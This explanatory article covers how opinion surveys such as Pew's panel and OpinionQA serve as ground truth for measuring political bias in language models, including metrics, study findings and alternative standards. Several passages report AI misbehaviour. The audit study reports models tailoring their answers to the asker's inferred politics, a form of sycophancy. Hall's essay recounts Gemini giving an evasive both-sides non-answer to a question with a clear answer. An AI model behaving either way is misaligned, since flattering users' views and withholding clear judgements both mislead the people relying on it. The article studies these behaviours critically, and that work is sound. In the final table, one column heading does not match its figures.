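# Using survey data as ground truth for measuring bias in language models, and the limits of a single reference survey

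## How a survey is used to measure a model's bias

In an opinion survey, a polling organisation asks a sample of people the same questions and publishes the share who chose each answer. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same questions because they are text. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving models these questionnaires, recording how their answers were distributed across the options, and measuring how far that distribution was from the human one. The survey that supplies the human answers is called the reference survey, and the measured distance is called the gap. In most of this work, bias means a gap that leaves the model systematically closer to some people's views than to others'. Bias in this sense is relative to the people surveyed and does not imply that a model ought to match the public.

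### What a survey produces

The simplest product of a survey is a table of percentages. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is a typical example, reporting a survey on artificial intelligence that Pew, a US polling organisation, carried out in February 2026 with 5,119 respondents. It lists each question with the percentage for each answer below it. The "no answer" category combines people who skipped a question online with those who refused to answer it by telephone.

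The respondents belong to a probability panel, a group of people whom the pollster recruited by random selection and surveys repeatedly. Pew's panel is called the American Trends Panel, and each round of questions is called a wave. Opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, are more exposed to fraud. According to Pew Research Center, members of its panel hold one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month on average and earn about $11 per survey, whereas somebody running five AI bot accounts on opt-in sites could in theory collect $30,000 a month. Random selection also lets statisticians calculate how far a result is likely to stray from the population value. For Wave 195, in June 2026, Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives 3,488 respondents out of 4,069 sampled panel members and a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage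 points.

Even a random sample ends up unrepresentative, because some kinds of people respond more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by multiplying each person's answer by a survey weight, chosen so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose men make up half of a population, but 40 men and 60 women respond. Each man gets a weight of 1.25 and each woman a weight of 0.83. If 30 of the men and 30 of the women favour some policy, raw support is 60 per cent and weighted support is 62.5 per cent.

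The weighted share of people who chose each answer to a question is the reference distribution. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write it as

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h \, F(h, q)$$

where *H* is a set of respondents, *F(h, q)* marks the answer that respondent *h* gave to question *q*, and the weights *w* add up to one. *H* can be everybody in the survey or only, say, the Democrats. Leaving out the weights changes what the comparison is about: as Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, explain, unweighted answers describe the people who happened to respond, while weighted ones can speak to the population if the survey's adjustments are sound.

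Researchers then score the model against this distribution, which they treat as correct, or as the "ground truth". *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (Geng, He and Trotta, 2024) acknowledges that survey results deviate from the truth to some extent, but assumes that the survey is representative. Any error in the survey is therefore included in the measured gap and attributed to the model.

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a test of a model's bias needs some human standard in place of an answer key. Earlier work had probed models with political quizzes, such as the Political Compass test, or with propositions written by other language models. Those methods could show that a model took positions associated with the left, but not how many people held the same positions or who they were. Santurkar and colleagues list several advantages of surveys: experts choose the topics and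 test the wording, the fixed list of answers fits easily into a model's input, and each person's answer is recorded with their age, income, religion and politics.

### OpinionQA, step by step

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel fielded between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and privacy to family life. Each wave had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. The waves yielded 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Because a model receives each question alone, the researchers rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one, split lists of items into separate questions, and dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They then computed reference distributions for the US public and for 60 groups within it, defined by twelve traits.

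The nine models tested came from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. Developers had trained the other five further, on human demonstrations of good answers or human ratings of answers. All nine are now several generations out of date.

Each model received a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model's replies to this input alone are its default answers. To get steered answers, the researchers put a description of a group before the question. They wrote the description as an earlier survey question with the answer filled in, a short autobiographical sentence, or an instruction to answer like a member of the group.

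A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the researchers read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" directly instead of asking for answers and counting the replies. One example is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. With a Democratic persona in the input, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the four letters log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to add up to one puts about 55 per cent on "a great deal", 45 per cent on "a fair amount" and almost nothing on the other two. These shares are the model distribution. The rescaling discards the probability of every continuation other than an answer letter, which for some models was a large part of the total. The researchers checked that the letters together held at least 30 per cent of the probability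 on average.

Pew's questions usually also include the option "Refused". It doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the distributions and compared refusal rates separately. The models rarely refused in this format, some only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

The authors use a model's "opinions" as shorthand. They do not think that models hold opinions, and they take the answers to reflect the people involved in making the model.

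### Two ways to measure the gap

The remaining step is to put a number on the distance between two distributions. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance: the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps along the scale. They number the options 1 to *N*, divide the distance by its largest possible value, *N* − 1, subtract the result from one, and average over all the questions *Q*:

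$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[ 1 - \frac{W\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{N - 1} \right]$$

The score is 1 if the model's answers have the same distribution as people's answers on every question, and it would be 0 only if, on every question, all the people chose one end of the scale and the model always chose the other.

Suppose people's answers to a four-point question are split 40/30/20/10, in per cent, and the model's are split 60/30/10/0. The model has 20 points too many on the first option and 10 too few on each of the last two. Matching the human distribution to the model's means moving 10 points by two steps and 10 points by three, so the distance is 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.5. Running totals give the same result. The first three are 40, 70 and 90 for people and 60, 90 and 100 for the model, so they differ by 20, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 50 points, or 0.5.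 Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives 0.167, and subtracting this from 1 gives an alignment of 0.833.

The total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20, which means a fifth of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. Santurkar and colleagues rejected this measure because it ignores the order of the options. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same distance as one that always answers "not at all".

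The table compares several invented model distributions with the same human answers of 40/30/20/10 to show how the two measures behave. The last column gives the average answer on the 1-to-4 scale, which is 2.0 for the human answers.

| Model distribution | Wasserstein distance | Alignment | Total variation | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10/0 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 20/50/20/10 | 0.2 | 0.933 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
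| 20/30/20/30 | 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.8 | 0.733 | 0.70 | 2.0 |

Total variation is the same in the first four rows. The Wasserstein distance is larger in the third row, where a fifth of the answers have moved from one end of the scale to the other, than in the second, where a fifth have moved to the neighbouring option. It assumes that all steps are equal, so a move from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as a move from "not too much" to "not at all". On a question with only two options, the two measures are equal.

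The model in the fourth row spreads its answers evenly across the options, as random guessing would, yet it scores the same on both measures as the model in the first row, which leans strongly toward one end. Neither measure shows the direction of a lean or distinguishes a lean from noise. The model in the last row gives the same answer every time, but its average matches the public's exactly, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no gap.

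Geng and colleagues proposed another measure, the J-index, with this last problem in mind, because the simulated answers in their tests varied far less than the human ones. The J-index divides the overlap of the two distributions by their union. For a single group, this equals (1 − TV) / (1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance. In the worked example, it is 0.667. Like total variation, the J-index does not depend on the order of the options.

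The alignment formula averages over all questions equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions Pew asked about it. OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender and four on abortion. A model's answers on abortion could differ greatly from those of survey respondents with almost no effect on its overall score, and a dataset built from other Pew survey waves could rank the same models differently.

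### What the 2023 study found

None of the nine models matched the US public closely. All 60 groups, including the least typical, were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. To give the scores a scale, Santurkar and colleagues computed the alignment between pairs of groups on contentious topics. In the study's best-known result, most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. This compares a model's average over all topics with human disagreement on one particularly divisive topic, so the gap is rightly seen as large. But the two gaps may differ in kind. Democrats and Republicans hold different opinions, while a model can be just as far from the public because it concentrates its answers on one option.

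Since the score carries no direction, the researchers looked for one by comparing each model with each group in turn. The base models came out closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came out closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income respondents. The scores by political ideology in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* show the change for two base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, the most recent of the feedback-trained ones:

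| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

In the last column, text-davinci-003 scores 0.06 higher with liberals than with the very conservative. But this feedback-trained model is further from liberals (0.721) than davinci is (0.774). It is further than davinci from every group, and the difference is largest for conservatives. "Closer to liberals" is therefore true when comparing groups within text-davinci-003's scores, but false when comparing the model with davinci. The lean toward the wealthy is much smaller, with scores of 0.708 for people with family incomes of $100,000 or more and 0.692 for those under $30,000.

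Ada, the smallest model in the study, has the highest score in every row. With only 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), it is unlikely to be the best at reproducing American opinion. More likely, weak models spread their answers widely, and the formula tends to give such answers higher scores, as the even distribution in the earlier table showed.

Text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option for most questions. For example, it gave Joe Biden, then president, an approval rate of over 99 per cent, which no group of real Democrats would give. To find out which groups' opinions the model's answers matched, the researchers sharpened the human distributions until nearly all the weight sat on each group's most common answer. The model's answers resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. The overall score therefore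 combines the model's shift toward certain groups with the loss of disagreement within them.

It is less certain why feedback training had this effect. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an account of the study for general readers, says that a model can be influenced by the opinions of the annotators who judge its outputs and of the companies that employ them. The demographics are partly consistent with this explanation. The annotators described in an earlier OpenAI paper were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups that all nine models represented poorly, as were the widowed. But OpenAI had not published who worked on its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the annotators caused the effect.

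Steering the models by naming a group in the prompt helped a little. The researchers tried it for 22 groups on 500 questions where those groups often disagree, and nearly every model moved toward the named group, though ada did not. For each question, they kept whichever of the three prompt styles came closest to the human answers, which favored the models. Even so, the scores tended to rise by a similar amount for all groups, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

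The models' lean also varied by topic. The share of topics on which a model's nearest group was also its nearest group overall ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, which was liberal on average, was closest to conservatives on religion. OpinionQA has only 12 questions on that topic, so there is little evidence for this exception.

Some of these problems have persisted in newer models. Pew tested simulated respondents against its own surveys in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, a milder version of the error seen in the 99 per cent approval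 rating.

### The surveys in use since then

OpinionQA rests on one panel in one country. Other researchers have taken their human answers from elsewhere, and four surveys recur:

- The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes in the United States. Hou and Wang cite a 2026 result in which simulations of 1,052 adults matched 60.4 per cent of those people's answers when the model knew only their demographics and 72.8 per cent when it also had interviews and other survey answers. The people themselves repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time.
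- The American National Election Study, a survey of US voters. Argyle and colleagues used it with GPT-3 in the work that introduced "silicon sampling", the use of a model in place of respondents, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts.
- The World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. The latest covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies 101 questions from it to four models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
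- The European Social Survey, which takes place every two years. The round that Geng and colleagues used had 59,686 participants in 31 countries, from 875 in Cyprus to 8,725 in Germany.

Much of this later work is silicon sampling, which aims to replace or supplement survey respondents, not to diagnose the model. Researchers still compare the model's answers with the survey's, but they steer the model's answers and treat a large gap as a failure of the simulation.

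Nobody seems to have an exact count of the studies that use surveys to assess models. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) found 189 papers on the use of language models within survey research up to early 2025, but excluded papers that use survey data to judge a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) describes using surveys to assess models as a common evaluation method and lists 25 studies that put standardised questionnaires to models, nine of which use the World Values Survey.

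The studies in the same table differ widely on the last step. Sixteen of the 25 name a measure of agreement with human data, and they use eight different kinds. Only two use the Wasserstein distance. Libovický tested two of the common alternatives on four small open models. The mean squared difference compares average answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. The two measures correlated at 0.47 across all the models, languages and countries, and at 0.28 for Meta's LLaMA 3. In one case, LLaMA 3 answered with bare scores, drawn at random according to their probabilities instead of by always taking the most probable next token. This change brought it closer to Americans by the mean squared difference (0.098 to 0.073) but took it further away by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (1.71 to 2.99).

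## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

In Libovický's results, LLaMA 3 moved toward Americans on one measure and away from them on another. A researcher can't resolve this conflict without deciding what the comparison is for. "Bias" can refer to at least four different claims about a language model, and a survey can serve as ground truth for only some of them.

### Four claims that all go by the name of bias

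The simplest claim is that a model's default answers differ from the public's. A survey is a fair standard for this claim because it concerns only the two sets of answers. If 62 per cent of Americans favour a policy and a model puts 90 per cent of its probability on "favour", the gap is 28 points. That figure applies only to the population the pollster sampled.

Saying that a model favours one political side is a stronger claim, but a survey can at least show where each side stands. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured the Wasserstein distance from each model's answers to those of Democrats and those of Republicans. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent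 of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divide the parties most.

No survey contains the score that a neutral model would get. Defining neutrality as being closer to each party on half the questions conflicts with defining it as matching the public. Suppose a sample is 60 per cent Democrats and 40 per cent Republicans, and 90 per cent of the Democrats and 40 per cent of the Republicans support some proposal. Support in the whole sample is 70 per cent. A model that matches this exactly is 20 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, so it is counted as closer to the Democrats on this question. A model at 65 per cent is equally close to both parties but no longer matches the public. Polling data can't settle which of these two definitions to use, so researchers have to choose.

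A researcher may instead claim that a model is wrong about what a group thinks. To test this, the researcher can ask the model what share of Republicans support stricter gun laws, or have it answer as a Republican. The survey comes closest to being ground truth here, because it estimates a fact about the population that the model should get right. Text-davinci-003's near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden is an error if it is meant as an estimate of what Democrats thought, but a default answer is not an estimate of anything in particular.

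Default answers are also poor evidence of what a model can represent. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) sampled sets of four replies to everyday chatbot requests. On average, 15 per cent of the sets had at least one reply expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent had at least one that stressed economic and physical security. When the researchers told a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", those shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They conclude that the models can express the missing values but leave them out by default.

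The remaining claim is that a model's portrayal of the world differs from official figures, such as the share of women in an occupation. If women hold 80 per cent of the jobs in some occupation and a model makes the main character a woman in 98 out of 100 stories about it, the model exaggerates a real imbalance. An opinion poll is the wrong reference for this claim, because a poll that asked people what share of electricians are women would measure their guesses rather than the actual share.

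Official labour statistics are the right reference, but many of them come from surveys too. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* quotes Pew's remark that the United States owes much of its knowledge of labour markets and crime victimisation to polls. The American figures on women in each occupation come from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, so they also have sampling error, mostly for small occupations. Unlike opinions, the jobs that respondents report could in principle be checked against employers' records. A researcher still has to match the country, the year and the definition of the occupation. Agreement with the statistics is a suitable aim for a model that describes the workforce, but a model that sorts job applications should not prefer women because most people in the occupation are women.

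### From a gap to a charge of bias

Many readers take a gap between a model and a survey as proof that the model is biased. The step from one to the other needs three premises:

1. The survey estimates what the population thinks.
2. The model's survey answers reflect how it behaves in use.
3. The model ought to match the population.

The case for the first premise rests on random selection and weighting. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, accepts that a few hundred randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question, but doubts that the resulting percentage measures anything definite. An election forecast predicts a ballot count that will exist on a known date. The percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is vaguer, and most opinion questions have no ballot count to check the answers against. When Pew found that simulated respondents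 and real ones gave different answers, Recht asked which of the two was right.

Survey responses are surely better evidence than a model's answers of what people would tell a pollster, but what people tell a pollster can differ from what they think. Santurkar and colleagues list two known causes: answers can depend on details of the question, and the American Trends Panel has had trouble with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound respectable. These problems don't arise if the survey is treated only as an estimate of how the population would answer this question in this wording. Since the model gets nearly the same wording, that estimate is enough to show that its answers differ from the population's, but not that the model fails to reflect a nation's values.

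Similar leanings turn up when models write freely, which supports the second premise. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on requests such as writing help and travel tips, and scored the values in the replies. In English, nearly all the scores fell in the corner of the researchers' value map that combines secular views with an emphasis on individual autonomy. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote texts about debated issues and came out closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

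Multiple-choice answers shift with wording and format, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that they also shift with the identity of the person asking. By default, the six models they tested were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions in their set. That range fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when they added one sentence in which the asker, "as a conservative Republican", requested the model's view. It rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, although part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since the models started so far to the left.

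Törnberg and Schimmel think that even the default prompt implies a listener. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they had each model name the option that the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models named the option favoured by Democrats 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When asked to describe the person behind a question that gave no identity, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies. The researchers treat these reports as behaviour, not as evidence of the models' inner workings.

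This is good evidence that a single prompt cannot reveal a fixed political position. It is weaker evidence that the default lean is only a result of the models tailoring their answers to an assumed academic. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the results by no more than five points in either direction. That would happen if the models already answered as if to a researcher, but also if their answers depend little on introductions that don't mention politics. A user who never mentions politics may well get the default lean, but the answers may be quite different for someone who has told the chatbot about voting Republican.

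Models don't settle on one position in free writing either. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages that argued for a position, argued against it or treated the topic neutrally, then located each neutral passage between the two sides. Differences between requests to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in those locations, and the researchers attribute these differences to how each request was worded. A claim about how a model behaves in use therefore needs evidence from many requests and several kinds of asker, whatever the survey shows.

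### Should a model match the public?

The premise that a model ought to match the population has a developed defence. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response as often as some chosen population does. For a prompt *x*, a response *y*, a model *M* and a population *G*, the condition is

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

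Apart from leaving out refusals, OpinionQA's alignment score measures how nearly a model meets this condition on Pew's questions.

Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems should reflect human diversity. Training on human ratings usually fits a model to an average preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise. They argue that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and that when many decision-makers rely on similar systems, anyone those systems treat badly has no alternative. They add that many societies value the coexistence of competing views for its own sake.

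Zhang and colleagues add evidence that the present uniformity leaves people out. They had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four replies, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the models' English replies matched only 41 per cent of them. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people want a reply that affirms their faith while others want a secular one.

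The example also shows the weakness of proportional matching. If 40 per cent of the population would want religious comfort, the model offers it 40 per cent of the time, so a religious mourner who asks once will probably not receive it. A model that can give either reply and has some way to determine which one fits would serve that person better. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability steerable pluralism, and they concede that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

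They admit other limits too. Proportional matching reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also needs a target population, and it is unclear whose distribution a general chatbot should follow. For many open-ended requests, there may be no data on how often people would give each response. Their case is strongest for models that simulate a population or help researchers pilot a questionnaire. Treating the survey as ground truth is most justified in those uses, because a mismatch means the model is wrong about what people think.

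Another ideal for advice on contested questions is Overton pluralism, in which a single answer sets out all the reasonable views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument from 2024 that developers should move from the distributional ideal to this one. A survey would still be useful for identifying the views with substantial support, which a good answer would have to mention, but its percentages would not determine how often the model should endorse each view. This approach risks false balance if the list of reasonable views is badly drawn.

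Some hard cases test the matching premise more severely.

If 60 per cent of the public gets a two-option factual question wrong, the OpinionQA formula gives a model that always answers correctly an alignment of 0.4. A model that is always wrong gets 0.6, and one that tosses a coin gets 0.9, though nobody wants a model that does that. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes a related point in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, that neutrality and truth are different things. In Hall's example, Google's Gemini was asked in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done society more harm. It answered that both were bad and left the judgement to the individual. Hall argues that a model should give a clear answer where the evidence is overwhelming.

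Prejudice raises the same difficulty, but there is no factual answer to use instead. If most people in a country hold a demeaning view of a minority, a model that matches their answers will repeat that view to most users. Santurkar and colleagues mention racist views as a case in which higher alignment would be undesirable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first and matching the distribution only among those that remain. That is sensible, but a person or a company then decides which answers are reasonable, so the survey is no longer the standard on the questions where the stakes are highest.

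Sometimes matching is impossible. A model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and the alignment score puts a limit on how close it can come. Write *A* for the alignment between two sets of answers, *M* for the model, and *D* and *R* for the two parties. Because the Wasserstein distance from *D* to *R* is never longer than a route through *M*,

$$A(M, D) + A(M, R) \le 1 + A(D, R)$$

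Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement. Their alignment with each other is 0.5, so a model's alignment scores with the two groups can add up to at most 1.5. A model at 80 per cent scores 1 with Democrats and 0.5 with Republicans, and a model at 55 per cent scores 0.75 with each. Every position from 30 to 80 per cent gives the same total, so the total is no reason to prefer one over another. Matching the national figure picks a point in that range by giving each person equal weight, which is one principle of fairness among several.

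A model may decline to take sides because its developer intended it to. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists avoiding unsolicited political opinions among the company's aims for Claude. OpinionQA is poorly suited to such a model. Its alignment score excludes refusals, and a model that shows neutrality by splitting its probability evenly between two options is 20 points off on any question where the public divides 70 to 30. The more consistently a model withholds opinions, the less its gap from the survey results reflects favouritism toward any group.

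Santurkar and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about their own dataset, OpinionQA. They describe it as "a probe rather than a benchmark", meant to help developers understand a model and users notice whom it represents badly. They warn against optimising for it blindly, because a model that perfectly represented human opinion would also reproduce human biases. Later researchers have not always kept to this distinction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and its international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment.

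The matching premise therefore holds when somebody uses a model to stand in for a population, but not as a general rule. For a chatbot that answers the public's questions, a survey can show that its answers resemble some people's more than others', but calling this bias requires a further argument about how the chatbot ought to behave.

### Measures that replace the survey with another standard

Several groups have started from that further argument and built their tests on it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from an emotionally charged liberal wording to an equally charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, one version speaks of "racist border militarization" and another of a country "being invaded". A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each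 written reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The ground truth here is the standard of objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Staff wrote reference replies to illustrate the standard and used them to develop the grading instructions. A model that voiced opinions in the same proportions as the public would pass a survey comparison but fail this test, because the test counts it as a fault when a model presents opinions as its own.

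OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30 per cent lower for the GPT-5 models. Even the reference replies did not score zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in actual use show signs of political bias. But that is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so readers can infer little from it about how ChatGPT responds when somebody asks about politics.

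Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses symmetry as its standard. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The test doesn't require data on public opinion because it compares the two replies with each other.

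Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97 per cent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). The conditions differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts and Gemini and GPT-5 ran without them. The test recorded refusals and mentions of opposing views separately. Opposing views appeared in 46 per cent of Opus 4.1's replies, the highest share of any model.

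Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors' models, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the largest disagreement, over Llama 4, arose because the graders differed on what counted as help. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

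Work from 2026 confirms that the level of such scores depends heavily on the grader. Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's procedure to 12,318 pairs in 16 languages, and their chosen grader marked 14.5 per cent of the pairs as uneven. When they compared three graders from different developers, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent, a wider spread than the gap between most models in Anthropic's ranking. The graders did agree that scores were lowest on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all 11 models.

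A stricter version of the symmetry standard gives much lower scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that strong opinions are not a sign of bias if they are consistent, just as a person who dislikes all animals equally has no bias against cats. They gave models the same instruction about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and graded the replies in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two replies match in tone and framing, and helpfulness consistency measures whether both do what the user asked. A model that hedges everything does well on the first measure but badly on the second, so it does not count as balanced.

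| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5 | 95.1 |

The last row comes from a model that Phan and colleagues trained to treat paired subjects alike. Its success shows that developers can train for symmetry directly. But symmetry is a good standard only if the pairs are well matched. The researchers decided that Obama is the counterpart of Reagan, and that Islam, which they label left-coded, is the counterpart of Christianity. If there are more historical grounds for criticising one member of a pair, an accurate model will look inconsistent.

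Lerner and Yvon measure bias without asking models questions. They argue that a fair model should predict the texts of all political parties equally well. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, and related quantities for ten models and texts in 37 languages. In one comparison of manifestos, they ranked five families of parties by how well each model predicted their texts, on a scale where equal treatment would give every family 2.0. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3 and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8. The method works on models that haven't been trained to answer questions. But equal predictability may not amount to fairness, because parties also differ in how conventionally they write and how much of their writing is online.

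People can also judge the models' replies directly. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans of both parties to compare pairs of anonymised answers. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and people of both parties rated unslanted answers as better.

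This design uses the American public's perception as ground truth. Survey respondents judge whether a model's answer treats a question fairly, rather than supplying the opinions it should match. This is closer to what most people mean by bias, and a model that declines to take sides can do well. The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive evidence, because Democrats had little reason to complain about answers that leaned their way. But perception has limits as a standard. Hall concedes that an accurate answer may seem slanted and a neutral-sounding one may be false. The result also depends on who rated the answers, just as a reference distribution depends on who answered the survey.

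According to Hall's essay, the grades that language models give for political bias often differ from the judgements of real Americans. Gemini does well by both methods. But in ratings from late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and a few months later Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's automated test. The two results are compatible, since a model can help both sides equally when they ask for arguments and still lean left when asked an open question.

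## Choosing the reference survey and knowing its errors

Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which supplied the human answers in OpinionQA, is one of the more carefully run surveys available. Its percentages are still estimates, and Pew documents the panel in enough detail to show how it produces them.

### From an address list to a published percentage

Pew conducted Wave 195 from 22 to 28 June 2026 with people who had joined its panel since 2014. Before 2018, Pew recruited members by calling random telephone numbers. Since then, it has drawn a random sample of homes from the Postal Service's address list and mailed each a letter with a small payment. The adult with the next birthday takes part, which prevents households from choosing the person most interested in surveys.

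Most of the people Pew Research Center approaches are not included in its published figures. The rates below come from Pew, and the last column applies them to 1,000 people.

| Step | Share who continue | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel, if invited | 74% | 89 |
| Are still active when Wave 195 begins | 40% | 36 |
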